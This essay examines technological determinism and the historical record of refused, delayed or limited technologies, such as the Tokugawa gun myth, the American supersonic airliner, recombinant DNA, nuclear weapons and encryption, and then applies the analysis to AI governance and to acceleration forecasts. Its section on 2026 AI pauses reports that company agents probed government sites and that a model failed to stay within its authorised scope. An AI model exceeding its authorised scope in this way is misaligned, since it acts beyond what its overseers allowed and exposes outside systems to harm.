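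In *Technological Change and the International System*, Milner and Solstad similarly argue that most states depend on technology from abroad, and that leaders do more to speed up its adoption when they fear attack or coercion by other countries. If this is right, the pressure to adopt a technology increases with rivalry between states, so a society in a region with little rivalry may be free to refuse it.

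Dafoe's main historical case is Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, the military rulers who governed from the early seventeenth century until the 1860s. He wanted an example of a society that had deliberately resisted competitive pressure. As he tells it, Japan had firearms, and the shoguns gathered the gunmakers in one place and paid them not to make guns, until people forgot how. This lasted about two hundred years. In 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry of the United States arrived with steamships that moved against the wind. He demonstrated his cannon and gave the Japanese white flags to raise if they wanted a bombardment to stop. After some fifteen years of upheaval, a new government set out to learn everything it could from the West. Dafoe concludes that Japan could choose only as long as stronger countries left it alone.

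According to lecture notes from Clemson University, the historian David Nye uses the same story, Japan's success in giving up guns, as a counterexample to determinism. Nye emphasizes that a society refused a powerful weapon, while Dafoe emphasizes that the refusal ended.

Both rely on the claim that the Japanese gave up the gun, which is false. The story comes mainly from a 1979 book by Noel Perrin, a professor of English. Enomoto (2018) explains in *Giving Up the Gun* that Japanese historians have rejected it since the 1980s for lack of evidence. The ruler Toyotomi Hideyoshi did order peasants to hand over their weapons, including firearms, in 1588. In practice, officials cared mostly about swords, because carrying one marked a man as a warrior. Peasants kept guns for hunting and for killing animals that damaged crops.

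Surviving counts show that Japanese villagers still owned many guns after 1637, when Perrin thought the Japanese stopped using them. Villagers in the main parts of the Kumamoto domain owned 1,630 guns in 1634 and 2,173 in 1641. In the Matsumoto domain in 1687, peasants had more than 1,000 guns, while the warriors had 200. The villages on Shiiba mountain had 436 guns among 955 households in 1745, and 586 guns in 1836.

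The shoguns restricted gunmaking, and production fell steeply, but historians of Japan tend to attribute the decline to peace. *Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 4)* quotes two of them. Peter Lorge writes that peace had made Japan's gunpowder revolution irrelevant, and Conrad Totman that guns went out of style because war ended. Japan's isolation has also been exaggerated. In the Association for Asian Studies' *World History*, Steve Ericson says that few specialists still believe the early shoguns adopted a policy of complete seclusion. Smith, in *Five Myths About Early Modern Japan*, calls the familiar story of a closed country that Perry opened a mythology.

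This correction partly helps Dafoe. If Japanese armies needed fewer guns because the wars had stopped, and the country rearmed when foreign warships appeared, then competition explains both the decline and the recovery. But he chose the story as an example of a society deliberately rejecting an advantageous weapon, and it no longer shows that. Nor had Japan rejected Perry's steamships, which came from an industrial economy it had never had. The events of 1853 are still good evidence that a weaker country may have to adopt a stronger one's technology quickly, but they are much less useful for judging whether a society that understands a technology can decide against it.

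Dafoe's other case is the British electricity grid, where people disputed the form of the technology but nobody refused it. He dates Britain's move away from small local systems to the Second World War, but it must have been the First, because Parliament voted for a national grid in 1926. The example suggests that a war can speed up a change that rising costs have already made likely.

However, competition does not determine every feature of a technology. *Technological inevitability* cites the sociologist Frank Dobbin's work on railways in England, France and the United States. Competition among the three countries throughout the nineteenth century may have forced them all to have railways, but they had very different traditions of public policy and used the same basic technology in substantially different ways.

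### Exceptions to the rule

Barnett and colleagues try to explain why people have held back some technologies. They argue that a country can easily restrict nuclear power because coal, oil, gas and hydroelectric dams do the same job for about the same cost. They say the real test is a technology with no substitute, such as nuclear weapons, which several countries built despite international efforts to stop them. They grant that human cloning looks like a true exception, but cloning would take many decades to give any country an advantage, and only about one generation has passed since it became feasible. They accept that governments may be able to delay or regulate a powerful technology, and deny only that people can go without it altogether.

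Drago thinks nobody could test this thesis. Barnett and colleagues first say that technologies appear almost spontaneously once the conditions are right, but later limit the claim to technologies with overwhelming advantages. If people then decline to build something, a determinist can always reply that its advantages can't have been overwhelming, so nothing that happened could count against the thesis.

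The charge is partly fair. A determinist could avoid it by first estimating a technology's advantage, such as how much it would add to a country's output or military strength, and only then checking whether countries adopted it. Barnett and colleagues do something like this with cloning, since a cloned child takes twenty years to grow up whether or not governments have banned the practice. But they apply the test to a few examples of their own choosing, including Britain's ban on exporting industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, which smugglers defeated, and the American attempt to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s, which collapsed within five years. In both cases one government tried to control something that people in other countries wanted. Neither case shows what would happen if all the main rivals agreed to hold back.

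Drago has another reply, which I think is stronger than the charge about testing, because it accepts the point about substitutes.

For a long time, nothing could replace fossil fuels at a similar price. Wind and solar power became competitive because governments and investors chose to keep funding them while they were still too expensive. So even if people cannot refuse a technology that has no substitute, they may be able to create a substitute.

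Differential technological development means speeding up a safer technology so that it arrives before, or instead of, a more dangerous one. Dafoe gives the example of the seat belt, which could have been invented before the car. He considers the idea very important and thinks the whole field of AI safety rests on it, but he doubts that it can work often. It requires finding two workable paths, one of which nobody is already pursuing, and foreseeing where each leads. Firms would pay a great deal to know even the next workable step.

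### The step to AI

The last premise is about AI itself, which Barnett and colleagues reason could raise productivity almost everywhere because a machine could in principle perform any task. A country that did without it would therefore soon fall behind. They use the example of cleaning a room to answer the many people who hope for AI that assists workers and never replaces them. A person with a better vacuum cleaner still has to be in the room, but a factory can build a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms without anyone there. They think the same reasoning applies to virtually every job.

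This is a sound reason to expect strong demand for such machines, though not enough to show that they are inevitable. Barnett and colleagues write that AI which fully replaces workers "will likely be far more competitive, making their creation inevitable", but a likely premise supports only a likely conclusion. And we can't predict when engineers will manage to build a machine, or at what price, just from knowing that it could perform a task in principle.

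Drago doubts that AI systems that fully replace people must win out over tools that help them. The tools have more potential customers, so their makers might learn and improve faster, as makers of solar panels did. Powerful AI for narrow purposes, such as predicting the shapes of proteins, might also deliver many of the benefits. He warns that people buy the tools that help them with their wages, so the market for those tools could shrink if replacement came first. He admits that he cannot guarantee any of this would work.

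He also finds it odd that people who believe a future is inevitable need to recruit for it. He notes that Karl Marx called the workers' revolution a law of history and then wrote a pamphlet to bring it about. Barnett and colleagues can answer that they can consistently believe full automation will come anyway and want it to come sooner. But if recruiting a few engineers can bring the date forward, the date is not fixed, and other people's decisions could delay it.

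Drago thinks such decisions matter unusually much in AI because so few people can do the most advanced work. He cites a researcher who turned down a billion dollars from Meta. By Drago's own account, the researcher accepted when Meta reportedly added another five hundred million, so the story also shows that incentives can reverse a refusal.

*Water Above the Ocean*, a reply by a self-described technodeterminist, accepts much of the argument about incentives but rejects the conclusion. Water runs downhill, but some stays frozen in glaciers for a million years. Similarly, the Amish still live without much of modern technology. More importantly, how a change happens matters even when the outcome is inevitable. On this view, Britain was always going to lose its empire, yet Canada and Australia became independent slowly and peacefully, while the end of British rule in India displaced millions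 and killed hundreds of thousands. A slower transition to AI would likewise give people more time to prepare. Full automation also would not determine who owned the machines or who received the income from them.

### What survives

The claim about eventual arrival is the best supported of the four. If research continues, it is reasonable to expect that someone will obtain any capability that is possible and would bring large advantages. Multiple invention and competition both support this expectation, but it is not a law, because nobody can observe the inventions that people will never make.

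The claim about dates holds only loosely. In a connected world with many researchers, an invention that is cheap to attempt will probably be made soon after its prerequisites are in place, but one that costs billions may not be made until someone decides to pay for it. The claim about form fails for most purposes, as railways and movable type show, although costs can rule out some options.

Whether a country can refuse a decisive technology depends on what its rivals do. A country that gives one up alone takes a serious risk, and Dafoe's theory explains why. But if its rivals give it up too, and each can check that the others have, the pressure he describes largely disappears.

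## Technologies that were refused, delayed or limited

Technological restraint is a decision to forgo, delay or limit the development or use of a feasible technology that someone had reason to want. If people had no choice about technology, such decisions would be rare and would not last. Two research projects have looked for cases of restraint.

### Collecting the cases

AI Impacts, a group that studies how AI may develop, runs the *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, which collects cases where somebody could have expected to gain a good deal from a technology but held back because it would have harmed others. The researchers gathered candidates by brainstorming, asking people and reading, and then chose promising ones to study.

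As of October 2023, AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* listed three cases that had been investigated, which were nuclear power, geoengineering and human challenge trials, and eleven more that were plausible. Geoengineering here means cooling the planet, for instance by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere. In a challenge trial, doctors deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine faster.

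AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* draws lessons from these studies by Jeffrey Heninger. Social norms can hold back a very valuable technology, especially when enforceable rules support them. Regulators have reason to be cautious because people blame them for approving something harmful but seldom for blocking something good. Scientists have the most influence while a technology is young. Geoengineering might cost $1–10 billion a year and save $1–10 trillion, yet opposition from climate scientists and activists has stopped even small experiments. Scientists can also encourage research. After a prominent scientist broke the taboo on geoengineering in 2006, the number of papers about it rose more than twentyfold in two years.

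The main weakness of these cases, as AI Impacts admits, is that it is often unclear who had a strong incentive to pursue the technology. Challenge trials might have brought COVID vaccines into use more than a month earlier and saved many thousands of lives. But Pfizer and Moderna would not necessarily have earned more by selling their vaccines sooner, so forgoing the trials may not have required much restraint.

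Matthijs Maas, a researcher in AI governance, has made a much larger collection of about 160 candidate cases, though he said that many needed much more analysis. He describes some of them in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), and several of these don't belong in a list of refusals. Weavers went thousands of years without the flying shuttle because nobody had thought of it. English investors avoided mechanised sawmills because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them. Maas also includes the Tokugawa ban on firearms, although historians of Japan had rejected that account decades earlier.

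Other examples on his list are better. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up work on radiological weapons, which would have scattered radioactive dust. According to *The history, epistemology and strategy of technological restraint*, a longer version of the same essay, they did so even though an attempt to ban such weapons by treaty had failed. Maas thinks the record should make people slightly more optimistic about restraint, but he doesn't claim that restraining AI would be easy or wise.

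### The American supersonic airliner

In 1963 President John F. Kennedy committed the United States to building a supersonic airliner that would be bigger and faster than the British and French Concorde. Popular Science's *Supersonic jets want a comeback. But can Americans stand the boom?* describes the project's trouble with sonic booms. An aircraft flying faster than sound trails a shock wave, which people on the ground hear as a boom all along the route, in a strip that one critic put at 40 to 60 miles wide.

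In 1964 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) exposed Oklahoma City to eight sonic booms a day for six months to find out whether people would get used to them. Residents became less tolerant. The share who said they could live with the booms fell from 91 to 73 percent, and the share who were more than a little annoyed rose from 37 to 56 percent. People filed more than 5,000 damage claims. The FAA still treated the survey as a success because nearly three-quarters of residents accepted the booms at the end.

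In 1967 the physicist William Shurcliff founded the Citizens League Against the Sonic Boom to oppose the planned American supersonic airliner, the SST. Environmental groups joined the campaign, economists doubted that the aircraft would pay for itself, and atmospheric scientists warned that its exhaust might damage the ozone layer. In March 1971 the House of Representatives voted 215 to 204 against further funding. The Senate did the same a week later, by 51 to 46, even though President Nixon lobbied uncommitted senators until the vote, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Senate Defeats SST*. The project would have kept its funding if six representatives and three senators had switched their votes. In 1973 the FAA banned civil supersonic flight over American land.

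This was a real refusal, because the government had chosen a builder and rival powers were going ahead. But the United States gave up little beyond prestige and some hours of travelling time. Passengers could still cross the country in ordinary jets. The only airlines that ever flew Concorde were two owned by their governments, and no rival became richer or stronger because of the American refusal.

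The ban may now be ending. In June 2026 the government proposed replacing it with a noise limit, and it aims to finish the rules by mid-2027, according to the FAA's *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Announces Supersonic Flight Is Coming* (2026). DLA Piper's *Proposed FAA rule would allow civil supersonic flight over the United States* (2026) explains that aircraft with relatively quiet booms could then fly at supersonic speed over land for the first time in 53 years. If the new aircraft are as quiet as the FAA hopes, the ban will have achieved its supporters' aim of sparing people the noise. However, Popular Science points out that the FAA made its proposal before anyone had tested how communities respond to the new designs.

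### Limits that biologists set for themselves

Recombinant DNA combines genetic material from different organisms. In 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and several colleagues published a letter asking researchers everywhere to pause certain experiments with it. *Trust in Science* describes two kinds: those that might make bacteria more toxic or more resistant to antibiotics, and those with DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause cancer. The last comparable attempt by scientists to police themselves before that, according to Time's *Doomsday*, was in 1939, when a few physicists asked their colleagues to stop publishing atomic data that Germany could use. That appeal failed at first because Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published its results anyway.

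Berg's appeal was more successful. In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California, along with lawyers and 16 journalists, to decide whether to lift the moratorium. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* records that they agreed, though not unanimously, to let the research continue under strict guidelines. The National Institutes of Health issued the guidelines in July 1976.

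Some biologists had resented such caution from the beginning. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, Francis Black of Yale argued at an earlier Asilomar meeting that scientists who believed in their mission of controlling cancer should accept some risk. *Restricting dangerous research* reports that Soviet scientists continued recombinant DNA experiments during the moratorium. In November 1974, while the moratorium was still in effect, Stanford University applied for a patent on the basic techniques. The scientists who stopped were giving up a few experiments for a matter of months, in a field they all expected to continue.

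Scientists in Scotland produced Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, in 1996. Thirty years later, nobody has shown that they have cloned a person, and many countries forbid it. But Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 attempts, and a similar failure rate in humans would have put many women and babies at risk. People who want children usually have other ways of having them. Barnett and colleagues also fairly point out that cloning would give a country no quick advantage. Because disgust, medical risk and low demand also discouraged human cloning, it is hard to know how much difference the laws made.

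Germline editing changes an embryo's DNA in a way that its descendants can inherit. After a method called CRISPR made editing much easier, biologists responded much as they had to recombinant DNA. *Trust in Science* describes the same sequence of informal talks, a published call for a ban and then a larger conference. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited in the hope of protecting them from HIV. Scientists in China and abroad condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison.

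The agreement among scientists did not stop one man with fairly ordinary laboratory equipment. But his experiment did not start a race. Nobody stood to lose a market or a war by failing to copy it, and couples who carry a genetic disease can usually have their embryos screened instead. Whether the ban failed depends on how much harm one breach can do. This one put the health of a few children at risk, but a ban on a technology that could kill millions would have to prevent breaches far more reliably.

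### Nuclear power and nuclear weapons

Several countries have turned away from nuclear power, usually after an accident. Italians voted against it in a 1987 referendum, the year after the Chernobyl explosion. In 2011, after the Fukushima disaster, Germany decided to close its reactors, and it shut the last of them in 2023. In the United States, local opponents stopped a plant at Bodega Bay, California, as early as 1964, but the main obstacle was cost. AI Impacts believes that safety rules made American plants ten times as expensive to build. High interest rates and slower growth in demand for electricity also hurt the industry in the 1970s, so the rules probably weren't the only cause of its difficulties.

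Limits on building nuclear plants also meant that the technology improved more slowly. At first, each doubling of nuclear capacity cut the cost per kilowatt by the same percentage, as usually happens when people make more of something. From about 1970, regulation and public opposition reduced the number of new plants, so engineers had fewer chances to learn how to build them cheaply and safely. Nuclear power then looked expensive compared with other sources of power, which gave people another reason not to build it.

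It is uncertain how much Italy lost by refusing nuclear power. AI Impacts' list puts the losses at $1–10 billion and 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year, while its summary mentions tens of billions of dollars. A rich country could bear either loss. Italy instead burned gas and bought electricity from its neighbours, including nuclear electricity from France.

Nuclear weapons are a much harder test, since nothing else is as destructive. In March 1963, when there were four nuclear powers, Kennedy said he feared there might be ten by 1970 and fifteen or twenty by 1975. By 1975 six countries had tested a nuclear device, and Israel probably had weapons too. Today there are nine nuclear powers.

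Many more countries could have built the bomb than did. Maas cites a count of roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states undertook or considered, most of which they abandoned. Sweden was able to make a bomb by the late 1950s but had given up the idea by 1968, partly because of the expense and partly because a small arsenal might draw the country into a war instead of keeping it out. Public opinion had also turned against the bomb. South Africa went further and dismantled the six bombs it had made.

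Agreements helped limit the spread of nuclear weapons. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to develop them and received access to peaceful nuclear technology in return. The International Atomic Energy Agency tries to keep track of all the material that could go into a bomb. *Restricting dangerous research* explains that this is possible because making the material takes mines, reactors and special equipment, which other countries can detect. Governments also had other reasons to hold back. Many that did so were allies of the United States and relied on its weapons for protection.

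However, none of the strongest military powers has given up nuclear weapons. The record therefore supports only the limited claim that governments can slow the spread of a decisive weapon and keep most countries from getting it. Kennedy's warning also deserves some credit, because a forecast like his can turn out wrong because people took it seriously. He gave it while seeking a treaty to restrict nuclear tests, which he obtained that summer, and he said the weapons would spread unless such efforts succeeded.

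### Two controls that failed

The Biological Weapons Convention, signed in 1972 and in force from 1975, was the first treaty to ban a whole class of weapons of mass destruction. It now has 189 parties. But it provides for no inspections, and the Soviet Union broke it from the beginning. According to *Restricting dangerous research*, tens of thousands of people worked in a secret Soviet programme for two decades after the signing, until President Boris Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992. Other governments had no reliable way to detect the programme. When they negotiated the Chemical Weapons Convention, twenty years after the biological treaty, they set up an organisation to check that members destroyed their stocks.

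The treaty may have been useful despite the Soviet violation. No country now admits to having or wanting biological weapons, and many may never have started a programme. But a government that needed to be certain its rivals were complying could not rely on their having signed.

American controls on encryption failed for another reason, the spread of online trade. The United States classed cryptography as a munition in 1954, so exporting it without permission was a crime. Companies had commercial uses for encryption by the 1960s, such as protecting wire transfers, but the controls stayed in place. In the late 1970s researchers published methods that let strangers exchange secret messages without first sharing a key, and by the 1990s online trade depended on encryption. Campaigners printed restricted algorithms on T-shirts, and in 1996 a federal court ruled for a student who argued that publishing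 his source code was protected speech. The government dropped most of its restrictions in 2000.

### When restraint holds

The table compares the cases by what people could use instead, how easily others could detect a breach, and how well the limit lasted.

| Technology | What people could use instead | Could others detect a breach? | What happened to the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supersonic flight over the US | Ordinary jets | Yes, they would hear it | In force since 1973, now under revision |
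| Risky DNA experiments | Safer versions, after 1975 | Rarely | Scientists replaced the pause with rules |
| Human cloning | Other ways of having children | Perhaps only after a birth | No confirmed breach in thirty years |
| Germline editing | Embryo screening, in most cases | Perhaps only after a birth | He Jiankui broke it in 2018 |
| Nuclear power in Italy | Gas and imported electricity | Yes | In force for decades after the 1987 vote |
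| Nuclear weapons | An ally's protection, for some | Often | Nine countries have them |
| Biological weapons | Other weapons | Rarely | The Soviet Union cheated for twenty years |
| Strong encryption | Nothing as good | Rarely | The US gave up most controls by 2000 |

Substitutes clearly help, as Barnett and colleagues argue, but they are not always necessary. Drug companies and regulators did without challenge trials in the pandemic, although nothing could replace the weeks lost. Sweden gave up its nuclear weapons program even though no alliance guaranteed it nuclear protection. A determinist could answer that Sweden still benefited from the American arsenal, or that its conventional forces were good enough. But if anything that makes refusal bearable counts as a substitute, the claim that refusal requires a substitute is true by definition and can't help us predict which technologies people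 will refuse.

A better rule is that restraint lasts when those who hold back don't lose much to those who go ahead. A substitute can keep that loss small, and so can an ally's protection, a punishment for cheats, or an agreement that rivals can check. Low commercial value also helps, because fewer people gain by breaking the restriction. A restriction is easier to enforce against a few suppliers of reactors or enriched uranium than against everyone who can copy a computer program.

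Shared fear also gives governments a motive to accept the loss. Visible accidents increase this fear, and opponents of nuclear power still cite Fukushima. AI Impacts is unsure how much such accidents cause opposition and how much they just give existing opponents a memorable example. Public fear is also hard to direct. Chernobyl was a good reason to improve reactor designs, but much of the public took it as a reason to oppose all reactors.

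### Counting what never appeared

Maas believes people underestimate restraint because its failures are much easier to see. Nuclear tests made the news, while weapons that were planned but never built get little attention. Historians may also explain away a refusal by assuming the technology would never have worked.

This is a good reason not to treat the familiar failures of restraint as typical. But both collections have the opposite bias, since the researchers looked for cases where restraint succeeded. Some of the abandoned projects on Maas's list, such as nuclear-powered aircraft, were dangerous and expensive, and their sponsors might have dropped them anyway. Nobody can calculate how often restraint succeeds without a matching list of technologies that people tried and failed to stop.

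A better method would be to list the candidates beforehand and then see what became of them. Kennedy's forecast comes close to this, because he made it before anyone knew the outcome. The count of nuclear programmes is also useful, since it includes both the states that built a bomb and those that stopped. But a programme that a government only considered is not equivalent to one that had reactors and staff.

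It is unclear how long a delay must last to count as control. A determinist can always say that the technology will arrive eventually, and over a thousand years that may be right. But people who impose a delay usually have a more specific aim. Berg and his colleagues wanted time to work out safety rules, and they had them within two years. In January 2012, researchers studying how bird flu might spread between mammals announced a 60-day pause so that others could weigh the risks, and they extended it to about a year.

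A delay can reasonably be judged by whether it lasts long enough to achieve its purpose and whether the people who imposed it can decide when it ends. Twenty years of delay can fail this test if nobody uses the time or if a rival ends the delay for everyone, even though seven months can be enough in another case.

### AI and the pauses of 2026

AI meets few of the conditions that made restraint possible elsewhere. Maas observes that past projects were easier to drop when profit was distant and uncertain, or when a single institution controlled them. Several competing companies develop AI, and they sell products at every stage. BlueDot Impact's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements* adds that states funded and controlled nuclear technology in its early decades, whereas private firms develop most AI. AI Impacts warns that a data centre training a dangerous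 model may be hard to tell from one updating a search engine. It also doubts that scientists could impose a taboo now that so many people have built careers in the field.

The supply of hardware is more favourable to control. *Restricting dangerous research* argues that AI is harder to control than nuclear weapons because companies can rent computing power. This is true of ordinary systems, but the most capable ones need enormous numbers of advanced chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of these chips, using machines that only the Dutch firm ASML can supply. *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* argues that it is much easier to prevent an innovation than to stop other countries from copying it. If so, governments have a better chance of restraining the next generation of AI than of recalling models that people have already downloaded.

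In 2026 the leading companies held back several times after incidents in which their own systems had exceeded the limits set for them. OpenAI stopped part of its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, for two weeks that summer, and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August (OpenAI 2026, *Path to Astra*). In September it paused training of its most capable models again, and said it would resume only when it was confident that it had added enough safeguards (Associated Press 2026, *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*). It also shelved the planned October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope, according to Reuters (2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). Anthropic, which makes the Claude models,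 paused its riskier training environments for several weeks (Anthropic 2026, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*).

These decisions are evidence that competition sometimes leaves a firm a choice. OpenAI gave up a planned launch in a market where rivals were close behind. But the pauses were short, or had lasted only weeks by early October, and the companies were taking precautions, not giving up on developing AI. The pauses also differ from the temptations that AI Impacts collects, because much of the harm from another incident would have fallen on the companies themselves, through lawsuits, lost customers and stricter laws.

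If OpenAI pauses for a month, its own models can do less damage during that month, but the rest of the industry can go on as before. Anthropic had already concluded that a pause of its own would do little about what other firms were doing. In February 2026 it removed a pledge from its safety policy to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor (2026) reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that, under the new policy, the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over its competitors.

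Critics can reasonably regard the change as proof that companies drop voluntary promises as soon as keeping them becomes expensive. The change also closely fits Dafoe's theory, since Anthropic made its restraint depend on its position in the race. Yet the company paused some of its training six months later without the pledge, which suggests that its managers could still choose to pause when the delay was short and covered only part of their work. A longer halt would be harder, because no treaty or law obliges all the leading developers to stop together, and none of them can inspect the others' data centres.

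## Does technology progress ever faster?

How much a delay is worth depends on how fast a technology is advancing. Many people who expect AI to transform society soon think that technology advances quickly and that its progress keeps accelerating. Progress can be fast without accelerating. For example, a technology whose performance doubles every two years is improving fast, but it is accelerating, in the sense that matters here, only if the doublings start to take less than two years.

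### From coal to computers

The American historian Henry Adams (1904), in *A Law of Acceleration*, estimated that the power people got from coal had doubled about every ten years between 1840 and 1900, as miners dug more coal and engineers got three or four times as much power from each ton. He assumed that ocean steamers had improved at the same rate. He started with the 30,000 horsepower of a steamer in 1905, halved it for each earlier decade, and got 234 horsepower for 1835, which he thought accurate enough. He had no such figures for earlier centuries, and wrote that "theory may assume what it likes" about them. He concluded that, at this rate, every American alive in 2000 would know how to control unlimited power.

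World coal output rose less than tenfold during the twentieth century. Ten more doublings in that time would have multiplied the power from coal by about 1,000, and more efficient power stations made up only a small part of the difference.

Adams made a bolder claim in a 1909 essay, reprinted in *The Degradation of the Democratic Dogma*. He divided the history of thought into phases and supposed that the length of each, in years, was the square root of the length of the one before. The mechanical phase had lasted 300 years, from 1600 to 1900. An electric phase would therefore last about 17.5 years and an "ethereal" phase about four, which would bring thought to the limit of its possibilities in 1921. If the mechanical phase lasted another century, the end would come in about 2025.

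The calculation gives different results in different units of time, which no real law of history could do. Three hundred years is 3,600 months, and the square root of that is 60 months, or five years instead of 17.5. Adams may not have meant the dates as a sober forecast, since Burich (1987) argues that Adams's love of paradox has led readers to misinterpret his mixing of science and history.

Vernor Vinge had a better foundation, because engineers had measured the steady improvement of computer hardware. In *The coming technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) relied largely on this trend to predict that people would create greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. The "singularity" is his name for the point at which change becomes so rapid that earlier ways of predicting the future stop working. But the trend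 was in the speed of machines, and he had no comparable measurements of their intelligence.

Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, extended the claim to all technology. He argued that progress speeds up because people use the tools from each stage of development to build the next, and that when one method reaches its limits, a new one replaces it. Computing had already gone through electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. When Kurzweil plotted the speed per dollar of 49 machines, he found that it had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. He estimated that the overall pace of technical progress doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century would produce as much progress as roughly 20,000 years at the pace of the year 2000.

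He also gives a simple mathematical model. Let V be the computing power that a dollar buys, and W the world's knowledge of how to build computers. He assumes that

- V = c₁W, so computing power is proportional to knowledge;
- dW/dt = c₂V, so people gain knowledge at a rate proportional to computing power.

Substituting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = c₁c₂W. W grows in proportion to its own size, so its growth is exponential. Kurzweil then adds that people spend more and more on computers, which shortens the doubling time.

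The algebra is sound, but the conclusion depends on the assumption that each addition to knowledge improves computers by the same amount, however many improvements people have already found. If later improvements are harder to find, growth slows.

Kurzweil made forecasts with dates, so readers can check them. He predicted that by about 2023, $1,000 would buy 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, his estimate for a human brain. *Halfway to the Singularity*, a post in a personal newsletter, finds that by Kurzweil's own data the actual figure was about 100 times lower. Measured from the level his formula gives for 2000, the computing power that $1,000 buys doubled roughly every 18 months. Computing still got cheaper quickly, but the doubling time did not keep shrinking.

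### Why early data cannot settle the matter

Exponential growth has a constant doubling time. A quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every year follows the formula

X(t) = 2ᵗ

where t is the number of years. Logistic growth begins in the same way but levels off at a ceiling, because the growth at any moment depends both on how much there is already and on how much room remains. Rabbits in a fenced field multiply quickly until the grass runs short. With the same start and a ceiling of 100, the formula is

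X(t) = 100 / (1 + 99 × 2⁻ᵗ)

| Years | Exponential | Logistic, ceiling of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.98 |
| 3 | 8 | 7.5 |
| 5 | 32 | 24 |
| 7 | 128 | 56 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 91 |

For the first three years, ordinary measurement errors could easily hide the difference. In general, when the logistic curve has reached a share p of its ceiling, the matching exponential is higher by a fraction p/(1 − p). That is 11 percent when the curve is a tenth of the way up, and 100 percent when it is halfway. Early data are also of very little use for estimating the ceiling. If the ceiling in the example were a million instead of 100, the logistic curve would be at 1,023 after ten years, almost the same as the exponential.

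Some trends look steeper still. In hyperbolic growth the doubling time keeps shrinking, and the formula gives an infinite value on a definite date. The curve 10/(10 − t), for example, reaches 2 after five years, 4 after seven and a half, and infinity at ten. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues published a hyperbolic curve in *Science* that fitted two thousand years of world population estimates. It gave an infinite population on 13 November 2026. The population's growth rate peaked later in the 1960s and has fallen since.

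The essay *1960* describes a similar trend in the size of the economy. A Roman, a medieval Burgundian or a Victorian who extrapolated from the figures of his own time would have predicted an infinitely large economy by the early twenty-first century. The trend did not continue, even though its record was far longer than any we have for computers.

### The search for the ceiling

Theodore Modis, a physicist who has spent much of his career fitting S-shaped (logistic) curves, thinks Kurzweil's exponential is the lower half of such a curve. Kurzweil accepts that progress with each method levels off, but Modis argues in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012) that the succession of methods forms a larger S-shaped curve, which also levels off. Kurzweil does not deny that there are ultimate limits, but he expects none to matter to computing this century. They therefore disagree about how far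 away the limit is, which is hard to estimate from early data. Modis himself cites a study in which such estimates could be off by as much as 75 percent in either direction.

His method has had successes. Using data up to 1988, he predicted that AIDS would level off at about 2.3 percent of all deaths in the United States, while others were forecasting a far larger epidemic. The figures followed his curve until 1995, after which better medicines brought deaths down.

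He did much worse with the internet. He concluded that American use had already reached its ceiling, at 72 percent of the population, and that use outside America and the European Union would climb from 18 percent to 33 percent in ten years and then stall. Fisher and Severini put American use at about 92 percent and still rising. The International Telecommunication Union estimated in *Facts and Figures 2024* that 68 percent of the whole world was online. Internet use should have been an easy case for a logistic curve, since the share of people using anything cannot exceed 100 percent.

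Modis accepted that a new wave of growth might begin after a decade or so, once poorer countries had built the networks. This makes his view hard to distinguish from Kurzweil's, in which growth also comes as a series of curves that each level off.

Both men drew on the same list of milestones, the most important turning points since the Big Bang, which Modis had compiled from thirteen timelines. The milestones crowd together towards the present. An exponential curve fitted to them predicted new ones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, and in a later paper, *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis reports that none appeared. His logistic curve predicts the next one in about 2033. But there is no agreed test for what counts as a milestone. Somebody once told Modis that Facebook was as important as the internet and belonged on the list, and an enthusiast could nominate the image-recognition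 breakthrough of 2012 or the release of ChatGPT. Modis also admits that the milestones may seem to crowd together because people remember recent events better than distant ones.

### Moore's law

Moore's law is the example that Vinge, Kurzweil and Modis all had in mind. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year, and he expected this to continue for a decade. In 1975 he changed the forecast to every two years. The trend slowed early on, then kept roughly to its new pace for decades.

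How well Moore's law has lasted depends on whether one counts the transistors on a chip, which matters more for how powerful it can be, or their density, which is a better measure of miniaturisation. Intel's first microprocessor, in 1971, had 2,300 transistors. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, has 80 billion, which implies a doubling about every two years. But the H100 is also nearly 70 times larger in area, so the number of transistors per square millimetre doubled only about every 2.7 years.

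Modis expected the number of transistors on a chip to reach its ceiling in the late 2020s, at less than eight times the 2012 level. In 2012 Intel released a processor with 3.1 billion transistors, and within a decade the H100 had more than eight times as many. The H100 is a different kind of chip, but its makers faced the same limits on shrinking transistors.

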